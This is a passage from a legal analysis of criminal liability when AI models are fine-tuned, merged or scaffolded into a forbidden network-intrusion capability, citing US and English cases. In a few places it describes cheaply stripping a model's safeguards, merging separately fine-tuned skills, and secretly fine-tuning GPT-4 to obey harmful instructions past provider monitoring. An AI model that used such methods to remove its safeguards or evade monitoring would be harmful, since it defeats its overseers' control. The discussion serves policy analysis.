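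But the later person must be informed, and many people who modify models are not. Farquhar had also taken a sedative, and the Court of Appeal noted that if Field had given it to him covertly, Farquhar's decision to drink the whisky would not have been fully informed, because the sedative made the whisky more dangerous. The forewarned trainer could be in a similar position if it kept its test results secret. Someone who then fine-tuned the model to defend networks, without knowing that the result would pass the forbidden test, would not have made an informed choice to create that ability, so a court could treat the trainer as the cause of it.

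This gives the forewarned trainer a reason to publish what it found. Later modifiers would then know the risk and be more clearly responsible for their own choices. But a malicious modifier would also learn which method works. The trainer could reduce that risk by publishing the result and the general type of modification, but not the training examples.

Legislatures can also change the causal rule. In the *Empress Car* pollution case of 1998, an unknown person opened the tap of a diesel tank in a company's yard and the fuel ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution, because such interference was an ordinary fact of life. The offense was regulatory and required no guilty state of mind, and the Lords in *Kennedy* confined the reasoning to that context. A statute on dangerous models could adopt a similar rule for trainers, but would need to do so clearly.

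American courts are less consistent and often give foreseeability more weight. Congress has also passed a law under which a dealer faces at least 20 years in federal prison if death results from using certain drugs, even when the buyer took them freely. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the drug must ordinarily be a but-for cause of the death. A similar law about AI would cover the trainer, the modifier and the deployer, since each is a but-for cause on the figures in the example.

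A supplier can also be guilty for failing to act afterward. In *R v Evans* (2009), a woman obtained heroin for her half-sister, who injected herself and showed signs of an overdose. The woman stayed with her but didn't call for help. The Court of Appeal upheld her conviction for manslaughter by gross negligence, because she had helped create a danger that she knew, or should have known, was life-threatening. A similar duty to act would matter most while a trainer runs the model on its own servers, because it can then cut off a user. After releasing the weights, the trainer can do little more than warn people and ask websites to remove copies.

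### Helping the modifier or the deployer

According to the Court of Appeal's summary, academic critics of the earlier *Field* ruling argue that courts shouldn't stretch causation to punish people who help with another's act, and that such people should be guilty, if at all, as accomplices. Being an accomplice requires an underlying offense. As the Lords said in *Kennedy*, Bosque committed no crime by injecting himself, so Kennedy couldn't be his accomplice.

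In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court applied the requirements of an affirmative act and an intention to help. Rosemond had taken part in a marijuana sale at which somebody fired a gun, and prosecutors charged him with using a gun in a drug crime or helping someone else do so. The Court held that a helper who hadn't fired the gun was guilty only if he had known about it early enough to walk away. Under the same rule, a trainer is guilty only if it knows about the model's dangerous ability before it publishes the weights, as the forewarned trainer does.

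But Rosemond was an active participant in the deal. In a footnote, the Court gave the example of a gun-store owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the gun will be used. It declined to say what would prove the owner's intent. The forewarned trainer is closer to that owner than to Rosemond, and knows less than the owner because it can't identify the buyer.

Two older cases on suppliers help fill the gap. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. The Supreme Court held that knowing about the distilling would not make them members of a conspiracy they knew nothing about. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order company had for years sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. It gave discounts for large orders and kept selling after a warning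 from federal officials. The Court upheld its conviction for conspiracy.

The two cases came out differently partly because of the goods. Anyone could buy sugar, but the law restricted morphine because of its capacity for harm, so a seller could infer much more from huge orders of morphine. Direct Sales had also encouraged the trade and profited from it. A general base model that succeeds at intrusion on 1% of tries is more like sugar. A model that a trainer has specially prepared for intrusion and keeps supplying to a customer with no lawful use for it is more like morphine. Both cases concerned conspiracy, which requires an agreement, and a trainer doesn't enter into one with an anonymous downloader merely by publishing a file.

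The Supreme Court reached similar results in two recent civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. The Court held that providing a generic service open to everyone did not amount to "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused gunmakers of supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers joined in particular unlawful sales and wanted them to succeed. The Court drew its tests from the criminal law of aiding and abetting. In a criminal case, a prosecutor would have to meet them beyond reasonable doubt.

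Prosecutors therefore look for signs that the supplier shaped its product around the crime. Just Security compares the prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx. Managers of Backpage, a classified-ads website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them, coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators and built the business around the proceeds. Two pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated government warnings, but gave them the same delivery service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

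For the willing trainer, the equivalent evidence would be a training recipe for network intrusion published with the weights, advice on removing the refusals, or advertising on a criminal forum. If it published only the weights and never voiced its hopes, it might be guilty in principle, but a prosecutor would have little to show a jury. A license that forbids hacking is some evidence of innocent intent, though such a term is easy to add. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that such terms are hard to enforce and mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

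A statute that punishes recklessness could weaken the forewarned trainer's protection. Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice in the conduct that causes a forbidden result is also an accomplice in the crime if they have the state of mind the crime requires about that result. Many trainers release weights so that others can fine-tune them. If the crime were recklessly causing a model to gain the ability, the forewarned trainer could be an accomplice of someone who recklessly modified the model, even without wanting it to gain the ability. The risk is mainly in states that have adopted the Code's rule, because the Code is not federal law.

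English complicity also requires intention. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that foreseeing it is only evidence of intention. For about thirty years before that, English courts had treated foresight as enough in some cases where one member of a group committed a further crime. But a person can intend to help without caring about the outcome. *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958) gave the example of a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder. He can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the money.

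An accomplice need not know exactly what will happen. The court in *Jogee* accepted that someone may intend to help while it is still uncertain what the other person will do, and suggested an arms supplier as a possible example. A forewarned trainer that knew a particular customer wanted an intrusion tool would therefore be at greater risk in England than in the United States. If the trainer published the weights for everyone, a jury could still decide that it foresaw the crime but did not intend to assist it.

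England also has separate offenses in sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, all of which require an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime. Section 44 requires that the person intend to encourage or assist the crime, and foreseeability alone does not prove that intention. Section 45 requires that the person believe the crime will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist it. Under section 46, the person must believe that one or more of several crimes will be committed but need not know which.

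These sections don't require anyone to commit the crime that the helper has in mind, so they could apply on the day a trainer publishes the weights, before any modifier has downloaded them. In *R v Sadique* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld the section 46 conviction of a man whose business distributed chemicals that drug dealers use to bulk out their products. The chemicals had lawful uses, but the prosecution argued that he knew why his customers wanted them.

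Sections 45 and 46 are the greatest legal risk for a trainer that was warned in advance. To be guilty under them, the trainer must believe that someone will commit the crime, not just that someone might. A trainer that expects thousands of downloads could believe this without having any particular person in mind. Its best answer would be the Act's defense of reasonable conduct, under which a court considers the seriousness of the expected crime and the defendant's claimed purpose.

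The table shows how these rules apply if taking over the test network is a crime in both countries and a modifier or deployer later commits it. Neither country currently has a general offense of this kind.

| Trainer | U.S. aiding and abetting | English complicity | Serious Crime Act 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incurious | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, without a belief that a crime will follow |
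| Forewarned | Probably not guilty | Guilty only if a jury infers intention to assist | Guilty if it believed that someone would commit the crime, unless the release was reasonable |
| Willing | Guilty, if prosecutors can prove its purpose | Guilty, on the same condition | Guilty under section 44, even if nobody had committed the crime |

### The Tornado Cash prosecution

Roman Storm's case is the closest recent test of how far American criminal law holds software makers responsible for their users' crimes. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that hides the link between a user's deposits and withdrawals. Ordinary users want it for privacy, but thieves also use it to launder money.

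In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It reached no verdict on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that prosecutors want to retry him on both, which together carry up to 40 years. On August 25, 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla set the retrial for April 26, 2027. She had not yet ruled on Storm's motion for acquittal, which he filed in September 2025 and argued in April 2026.

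The prosecution relied on Storm's conduct as well as the code. In a release titled *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says that Storm and his co-founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profits. The office also says that Storm continued to move money from one large theft after the FBI had publicly attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

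Storm's lawyers argue that maintaining a lawful tool for ordinary users doesn't make him an accomplice of the criminals among them; prosecutors reply that he both helped launderers and profited from them, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. His lawyers have also cited a recent Supreme Court ruling, in a civil copyright case, that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for some customers' use of its service for music piracy. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, warned the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code others misuse.

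That warning seems too broad for a trainer who publishes weights and does nothing more. Storm's alleged help continued for as long as the service ran, and he could learn about particular thefts while still supporting it. The trainer's only act of help is the release itself, which usually happens before anyone has planned a crime. A company that runs the model on its own servers is much closer to Storm's position, especially if it sees a customer breaking into networks and keeps the account open.

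The verdict also shows why narrower charges appeal to prosecutors. The jury agreed on the charge about how Storm ran a business, but not on the two that tied him more closely to other people's crimes. Prosecutors might similarly find it easier to convict a trainer of releasing a model without a required license than of helping an unknown modifier.

The Justice Department's stated policy gives developers some reassurance. Just Security quotes an August 2025 speech in which Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's criminal division, said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for others' misuse. He was speaking about digital assets, although he described the law as neutral between technologies. The speech doesn't bind courts or later administrations, and the department has since pursued Storm's retrial.

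### Failing to prevent another person's crime

A legislature could make it a crime to fail to prevent someone else's offense. That could cover both a trainer who never looked into the risks and one who was warned of them, without stretching the law of causation or complicity. The UK took this approach to fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The offense has been in force since September 1, 2025, and an organization that commits it faces an unlimited fine.

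A large organization is guilty if an employee, agent, subsidiary or other person providing services on its behalf commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew. The organization has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. An organization is large if it has at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in total assets.

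The fraud offense wouldn't cover the trainer in the example, because strangers who download a file don't act on the trainer's behalf. A legislature could write a similar offense for AI that makes a trainer guilty if someone builds a forbidden system from its weights and the trainer had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. The incurious trainer would probably be guilty, since it tested nothing. The forewarned trainer ran a test and ignored the result, which is hardly a reasonable procedure. Trainers could no longer avoid legal risk by not testing, because without tests they would have no defense.

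The comparison with fraud fails because an employer can supervise, audit and dismiss its sales staff, while a trainer that has published weights can't supervise the people who download them and may never learn that they exist. An employer also stands to gain from the fraud, which is part of the reason for holding it responsible. Timing is another difficulty, because the fraud offense judges an organization by the procedures it had when the fraud took place. If a modifier committed the AI offense three years after release, the trainer would have to defend its procedures as of that date, when hardly any could still work.

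Supporters of open weights object that such an offense would deter publication, because a trainer's risk would grow with the popularity of its model. A model as popular as Llama might have 80,000 modified versions. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a forbidden system, the chance that at least one would become one is about 55%. Lawyers would probably advise the trainer to keep the weights private, even if the trainer could expect to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

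That would have drawbacks. NTIA notes that open weights let organizations use models for network defense without sending sensitive data to an outside company, and let independent researchers examine a model for faults. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 post on dri.es by the founder of the Drupal web software, adds that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy may protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer. The post proposes assigning responsibility by control. Trainers would answer for testing and the decision to release, product builders for the tools and permissions they give a model, and users for deliberate misuse. It supports blocking a release only if the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

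A trainer's lack of control over strangers is a good reason not to punish it for everything they do with the model, but it doesn't excuse the release itself. Because a release can't be undone, Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on evidence of safety, with more caution for more capable models. They also warn that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. The blog post concedes that releasing a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. It also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied critics' claims that the company wanted a ban on open weights, and called for mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

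The two sides are therefore closer on testing than on liability for what happens later. A legislature could make it an offense to release a capable model without testing reasonably foreseeable modifications, with the tests judged as of the release date. The offense would not depend on whether someone else later committed a crime. It would cover a trainer who chose not to investigate, but the law would also have to specify which test results forbid release. Otherwise, a trainer who knew of the danger could test the model and release it anyway.

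Such testing doesn't have to be very expensive. Repeating the modifier's fine-tuning would cost the trainer about $27,000. Removing safeguards costs even less. NTIA cites researchers who removed them from a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights for under $200. But a trainer can't try every set of examples that a stranger might choose, so the statute or a regulator would have to specify which modifications to test and how much to spend on them.

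## When does fine-tuning someone else's model make the modifier the offender?

Fine-tuning makes the modifier the offender when it gives the model the forbidden ability and the modifier has the state of mind the statute requires. The modifier is often a more natural principal than the trainer, because the modifier made the last change to the weights and that change produced the ability. If the modifier also knew what the fine-tuning would produce, that informed choice will usually stop a court from treating the trainer as the cause.

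In the original example, the modifier's model fails the test, so the modifier has not committed the offense as a principal. Suppose instead that the modifier uses better training examples and the model succeeds on 60% of single tries without scaffolding. If the modifier wanted an intrusion tool and tested the result, the modifier is clearly the offender.

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, gives a reason to treat this modifier as a maker. Zhang calls fine-tuning "capability reconfiguration" because it changes a model's behavior, risks and suitable uses, and objects that liability rules still treat it as an ordinary use of the model. On this view, responsibility should follow control, and the modifier controls the fine-tuning.

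Many modifiers publish only an adapter, a small file of trained values that users attach to the base model. Sun and colleagues count an adapter as part of a model but not as a separate model, because it can't do anything by itself. A modifier who trains an adapter has still developed the complete model, since the training requires running the adapter and base model together. Someone who only passes the file on distributes part of a model, which a ban on distributing a forbidden "model" might not cover. The UK's offense on image generators avoids this problem by using the word "thing" instead of "model".

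### A forbidden ability as a side effect

Suppose the modifier, wanting to defend networks, trains the model to find and repair software weaknesses. The model also learns to exploit them, and it now passes the test.

If the offense requires knowledge, a modifier who never thought to test the model for intrusion capabilities would normally be innocent. A modifier who discovers those capabilities only after training has not knowingly developed a forbidden model, but would be committing a new act knowingly by then publishing it.

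If recklessness is enough, a warning in the trainer's documentation or a training set full of working attacks would be evidence that the modifier was aware of the risk. The modifier could reply that the risk was justified, since the Model Penal Code takes the purpose of the conduct into account and better network defense is a good purpose. That reply is stronger for a tool kept inside one security company than for weights anyone can download.

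Prosecutors might also argue that everyone in the field knows fine-tuning is unpredictable. Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that even a little fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", a broad and unexpected change in a model's behavior. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which harmless, commonly used training data weakened models' safeguards. But these findings mostly concern how a model tends to behave, not what it is able to do, so they are weak evidence that a modifier expected a new skill at breaking into networks. Knowing that fine-tuning can have surprising results is not the same as being aware of a particular danger.

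Strict liability would make the modifier guilty without any of this. American courts are reluctant to read it into a serious crime. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute mentioned no mental element. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made it a machine gun. English courts also presume that serious crimes require a guilty mind, but they have made an exception for some weapons. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who had a stun gun and said they thought it was a flashlight.

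The argument for strict liability is that it would force modifiers to test their models, but a test can find a forbidden ability only once the model has it, and by then the modifier has already committed an offense of developing such a model. Strict liability would therefore punish careful modifiers who test and report the result, while careless ones might never be noticed. A legislature could reduce this problem by excusing modifiers who promptly delete the model and tell the authorities.

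Hacker and Holweg recommend that modifiers start with "consequence scanning", which means working out who the change could harm and how. They combine it with an engineering method that lists possible failures and ranks them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. After training, the modifier should run the same tests on the original and modified models and compare the results.

In the example, a jump from 1% to 60% would be obvious within a dozen tries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 1% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the modifier would need about 425 tries with each model. At 100,000 tokens per try, those tries would use about 1.2×10^18 FLOP, or 1/42,000 of the compute used for the fine-tuning. Building realistic test networks and hiring someone who knows how to attack them would cost more. The modifier should also test with good scaffolding and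 repeated tries, because deployers will use both. Saved versions should be tested during training so that the modifier can stop before the model crosses the threshold.

A modifier who has access to the model only through a company's service may not be able to do all of this, and a court should judge such a modifier by the tests they could have run.

### Several modifiers and merged models

Suppose an intrusion takes two steps, finding a weakness and exploiting it. The base model succeeds at each step 10% of the time, which gives the 1% success rate in the example. Two people modify the base model separately. One trains it to find weaknesses 75% of the time, and the other trains it to exploit them 75% of the time. Each modified model completes the whole task only 7.5% of the time, but a third person then merges the two models.

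A simple way to merge models is to add both modifiers' changes to the base weights:

W = W₀ + (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀),

where W₀ stands for the base weights and W₁ and W₂ for the two modified sets. If the merged model keeps both skills in full, it succeeds on 56% of tries and passes the test. Real merges often lose part of each skill. For a model with 7 billion weights, the calculation takes about 3×10^10 FLOP, less than a trillionth of what the modifier in the original example spent on fine-tuning.

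The third person did almost no work but is the only one who made a model that passes. If they knew what the merged model could do, or were reckless where recklessness is enough, they are the principal. A ban on "training" such a model might not cover a merge, which involves no training, but a ban on "developing" or "making" one would. If the third person merged the models out of curiosity and never tested the result, there may be no guilty principal.

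The two modifiers would be guilty too if all three had planned this together. Their agreement would be a criminal conspiracy even if the merged model turned out to be useless, though under the general federal statute one of them must also take a step to carry out the plan. If the merged model passes, each of them could be guilty of the full offense under the English rules on joint enterprise, which cover people who commit a crime together with a common purpose.

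Conspirators don't need to know each other's names. In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), salesmen sold whisky above the legal maximum price for an owner they couldn't identify. The Supreme Court held that they had joined a single conspiracy, because they must have known that others were taking part in the scheme. Anonymous members of a forum would be in a similar position if they divided up the skills an intrusion tool needs and agreed that somebody would merge the results.

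Strangers who publish modified models for their own reasons have made no agreement with each other, even though each may well foresee that somebody will merge their work with something else. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a broker had arranged fraudulent loans for separate customers, and prosecutors charged them all with one conspiracy. The Supreme Court found several conspiracies, because most of the customers were connected only through the broker. The modifiers in the example have even less in common, since they have no agreement with the trainer whose model they share.

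Under England's Criminal Law Act 1977, people are guilty of conspiracy only if they intend or know that the facts that make their plan criminal will exist, even if the planned offense doesn't require such knowledge. Two people who agreed to merge their models without intending or knowing that the result would be a forbidden model could not be guilty of conspiracy, even if developing one were a strict liability crime.

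If the first modifier knows what the merged model would do and persuades an unsuspecting colleague to produce it, a court can also treat the colleague as an "innocent agent" and the first modifier as the principal.

The modifiers might also work in sequence, with the second starting from the first one's published model. The success rate would go from 1% to 7.5% and then to 56%. Each modifier would have multiplied the rate by 7.5, but only the second would have made a forbidden model. Blaming only the second is less arbitrary than blaming whoever takes a running total of compute past a limit, because the second can test the finished model and decide not to release it, while the first can't test what strangers will add.

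### Fine-tuning on the owner's machines

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples and chooses a few settings. The company's software then trains the model on the company's machines, stores the new weights there and gives the customer access over the internet. If the model becomes dangerous as a result, the customer supplied what made it so, although the company did all the computing.

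American courts have faced a similar question in copyright law. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company kept its customers' video recorders on its premises. A federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed record made the copy, not the company that owned the machine. It distinguished between giving a command to an automatic system and asking an employee to operate one. By that reasoning, a customer who uses an automatic fine-tuning service develops the model. If the provider's engineers select the examples and adjust the training by hand, they develop it as well. This was a civil case, and a criminal court need not follow it.

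Responsibility for other prohibited acts would be divided differently. Only the company ever possesses the modified weights. But the company and the customer might both be deploying the model, one by running it and the other by using it.

The mental element can be hard to prove against either the customer or the company. The customer knows the purpose of the training but can't inspect the weights, and the company's terms may forbid the attacks that a proper test would require. The company can inspect the examples and test the model but may have thousands of customers to check. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require model owners to vet customers, watch for fine-tuning on dangerous material and cut off anyone who attempts it. Owners might also have to run extra checks on large jobs, such as those using more than 10% of the original training compute. Many owners say they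 already monitor what their customers do.

Monitoring can fail even when the company tries to catch misuse. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who secretly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to act on harmful instructions, and inspecting the training data did not reveal it. A company deceived like this would have a good defense to a charge of recklessness, unless its staff saw a warning and left the model running. In that case it could also hardly claim to be a passive supplier, since it could have deleted the weights at any time.

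Zhang's framework includes a separate liability regime for data. This could suit hosted fine-tuning, where the most dangerous contribution may be a file of examples from someone who never handles the model. Williams and colleagues warn that a trainer might also split the work deliberately, by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune on data that the parent company is forbidden to use. They suggest placing responsibility on whoever has economic authority over the work. Criminal law can often hold the parent responsible already, because a parent that knowingly orders the crime is at least an accomplice.

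### Bringing out what the base model could already do

The modifier might argue that the base model already had the ability and that fine-tuning only made it more reliable. The experiments by Yue's group support this for much reinforcement learning. Zhang, by contrast, distinguishes fine-tuning from merely invoking capabilities that already exist. That distinction seems too general as a claim about how training works, but the legal conclusion doesn't depend on it.

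If the statute sets the threshold at a 50% success rate, a base model that succeeds on 1% of tries does not have the forbidden ability. A modifier who raises the rate to 60% has produced what the law prohibits, even if the base model already had the underlying skill. Similarly, distilling wine into brandy without a license is an offense even though the alcohol was already in the wine.

The argument is stronger under a statute that sets no numerical threshold, such as the American bill, because the base model's 1% might already count as a capacity to hack. But the modifier would still have developed and possessed a system with the forbidden trait, so the argument would only give prosecutors a reason to charge the trainer as well.

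If the legal test counts a model's refusal to do a task as a failure to do it, a modifier can also take a capable model over the threshold just by removing its safeguards. Hacker and Holweg would treat that as a substantial modification however little compute it used. The mental element is usually easy to prove, because the training examples make the modifier's aim plain. It is harder to prove if the modifier weakened the safeguards by accident while training the model for something else.

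### Proposals for civil and regulatory duties

Zhang, Hacker and Holweg, and Williams and colleagues write mainly about civil liability or regulatory duties, not crime. They disagree about how many modifiers the law should cover.

Hacker and Holweg treat a modification as substantial if it meets the Commission's one-third compute threshold or if consequence scanning reveals a major new risk, unless the modifier has extensive evidence to the contrary. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would be insubstantial, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear regulator might not be. The modifier in the original example used only 10% of the base model's compute, but training on network intrusion would probably count as substantial because of the risk. Anyone who makes a substantial modification would take on a provider's duties under the AI Act, though in the longer term Hacker and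 Holweg would prefer lighter duties designed for modifiers.

They want the same line to apply in product liability. EU member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 2026. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, but is liable only for defects connected with the modified part. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a similar rule for American states. Its model bill would treat frontier developers as manufacturers of their models unless a third party has substantially altered them.

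The Commission's guidelines don't specify who is responsible when a modification is too small to create a new model, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider is responsible. Hacker and Holweg think holding the original provider responsible makes little sense, since it often won't know about the fine-tuning.

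Williams and colleagues would nevertheless start with the trainers, who are few and generally well resourced. They would require trainers to consider likely modifications when assessing risk, and would regulate modifiers only if voluntary guidance and duties on trainers proved insufficient. Even then, the rules would cover only those who modified an already regulated model. The modifier must also have significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or have had another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. Modifiers who met these conditions would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

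The table applies the proposals to the modifier who wanted to defend networks and created the forbidden ability by accident.

| Proposal | What makes a modifier responsible | The accidental modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Control over the fine-tuning and a foreseeable gain in ability | Responsible if a reasonable person would have foreseen the gain |
| Hacker and Holweg | Heavy use of compute, or a major new risk | Probably responsible, because scanning would reveal the risk |
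| Williams and colleagues | A regulated base model, plus knowingly altered safeguards or reason to expect unacceptable risk | Probably not covered, because the base model is too small |

The last result is a weakness in the plan of Williams and colleagues, who concede that a less advanced model could in theory become unacceptably dangerous after enough improvement. They accept a narrower scope to avoid burdening thousands of harmless modifiers. That may be sensible for a duty to register, but a criminal offense aimed at dangerous abilities would have less reason to exempt someone because the starting model was small.

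### When the sanction is prison

Parts of these proposals would have to change if a modifier could go to prison. Zhang would ask whether a gain in ability was objectively foreseeable, and Williams and colleagues would rely partly on whether the modifier had reason to believe the risk was unacceptable. Both tests are close to negligence, which is a common basis for damages but an unusual one for a long prison sentence. Under a criminal statute, guilt would normally depend on what the modifier actually knew.

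Hacker and Holweg reach part of their conclusion by analogy. They argue that the AI Act's explicit rule for people who substantially modify high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose models. A regulator or civil court might accept that argument, but a criminal court in Europe could not convict anyone on that basis, because the European Convention on Human Rights forbids extending an offense by analogy to the defendant's disadvantage.

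Civil law can also divide responsibility in ways that criminal law can't. Where the base model and the modification both contribute to harm, Hacker and Holweg would make the trainer and the modifier jointly and severally liable. The victim could claim the full amount from either, who could then seek a share from the other. Criminal punishment can't be shifted between defendants in this way. Prosecutors would have to prove a guilty act and a guilty mind against each person separately, so there may be nobody to convict when strangers' work combines by chance to cause harm.

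Hacker and Holweg briefly call for stronger criminal law. It would apply anywhere in the supply chain, but only to people whose systems were used for serious crimes and who had broken duties important enough to justify criminal punishment. Regulation would come first, with prison reserved for modifiers who break the most important rules. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, similarly argues that liability after the event is inadequate for frontier AI, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' precautions in advance. The threat of prison is inadequate for the same reason, since it does little to deter a modifier who doesn't realize what the model has learned.

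Reporting duties also become a problem when possessing a forbidden model is a crime, because an honest report may amount to a confession. Zhang would require modifiers to disclose risks and keep records, and Williams and colleagues would require some to register. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered sawed-off shotgun because registering it would have forced him to incriminate himself. Congress then barred prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offenses, and the Court upheld the revised law in 1971. A statute that requires modifiers to report forbidden abilities would probably need a similar protection.

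## Can someone commit the offense without training anything?

Someone can commit the offense without training anything if the statute forbids making or running a dangerous system. If it forbids only training a dangerous model, the deployer in the example is innocent, because adding scaffolding and allowing ten tries doesn't change the weights the modifier published. That result is awkward, since only the deployer's setup passes the 50% test.

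### Why courts can't stretch the words

Under the principle of legality, a person can be guilty only of conduct that the law already defined as a crime when they did it. The principle gives people fair warning and leaves the choice of what to punish to legislatures. It also leads courts to read criminal statutes strictly, without adding conduct that the legislature left out, even if the legislature would probably have banned it had it thought of it.

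In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had transported a stolen airplane. The law on stolen motor vehicles covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which fits an airplane, but the Court held that in everyday speech a vehicle was something that moved on land. The House of Lords also read the law narrowly in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988), an early hacking case. Prosecutors had charged two men with forgery for entering an online service with other people's passwords. The Lords held that typing in a password did not create a forged document, and Parliament had to pass the Computer Misuse Act 1990 to make hacking itself a crime.

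The Supreme Court's bump stock case, *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), is a closer analogy to scaffolding. A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun without changing the rifle's internal mechanism. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The Court held that a rifle with a bump stock doesn't meet that definition, because each shot still needs its own function of the trigger. A similar rate of fire wasn't enough, because the statute described a mechanism. A ban on training also describes a mechanism, and a deployer who uses ordinary software to give a model the same ability doesn't use that mechanism.

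Strict reading has limits. American judges apply the rule of lenity, which resolves doubt in the defendant's favor, only if a statute is still seriously ambiguous after they have considered its text, context and purpose. A legislature can also define its terms as it likes. A court could enforce a statute that defined "training" to include connecting a model to tools, even though the word doesn't ordinarily mean that.

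### A model or a system

The table shows whether six possible verbs cover the deployer.

| Verb | If the law forbids a model | If the law forbids a system |
|---|---|---|
| Train | No, because no weights changed | No, unless the law defines training unusually |
| Develop | Probably not | Yes, by building the scaffolding |
| Make | Probably not | Yes, by putting the parts together |
| Possess | Only if the downloaded model is already illegal | Yes, once the parts are together |
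| Deploy | Only if the downloaded model is already illegal | Yes |
| Operate | Only if the downloaded model is already illegal | Yes, while the system runs |

Whether the downloaded model is already illegal depends on the testing method the law prescribes. If evaluators give the model one try without scaffolding, it scores 4%, and the deployer possesses nothing forbidden. If they may add good scaffolding and allow ten tries, it scores 57%. In that case, the modifier made a forbidden model, and the deployer possessed one as soon as the download finished.

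"Make" is the most useful verb for prosecutors, but it may not cover parts that nobody has assembled. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), a company sold a pistol with a kit that could turn it into a long rifle or a short-barreled one. Only the short-barreled rifle was subject to a special federal tax and registration. The law defined "make" to include putting a firearm together. The Supreme Court held that packaging the parts together did not make a short-barreled rifle, since they had an obvious lawful use. Although this was a tax case, the lead opinion applied the rule of lenity because people could be imprisoned under the same definition. By that reasoning, a deployer who keeps the weights and a general agent program in separate folders has not yet made a forbidden system. The deployer probably would make one by connecting them and giving them tools for attacking networks.

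Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, has already used the boundary between parts of an AI system to defend itself. Sun and colleagues describe how it told privacy regulators that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ between these places. In their review of academic and official documents, Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which describe a model only as part of a system. A legislature that wants to ban a model therefore has fewer established definitions to draw on than one that wants to ban a system.

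### An ability that exists only while the system runs

A fine-tuned model's improved weights stay on disk whether or not anyone uses the model, but the deployer's system has a 57% success rate only while its software is running with a budget of ten tries. It would succeed 49% of the time with eight tries and 53% with nine. On these figures, adding the ninth try makes a lawful system illegal, and that try takes about 1.4 seconds of an H100 chip's peak output.

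Criminal law has other sharp limits, such as speed limits, but a driver can check a speedometer. The deployer would have to run many tests to learn whether its system succeeds on 8% of single tries or 6%, and at 6% even ten tries would leave the system below the threshold.

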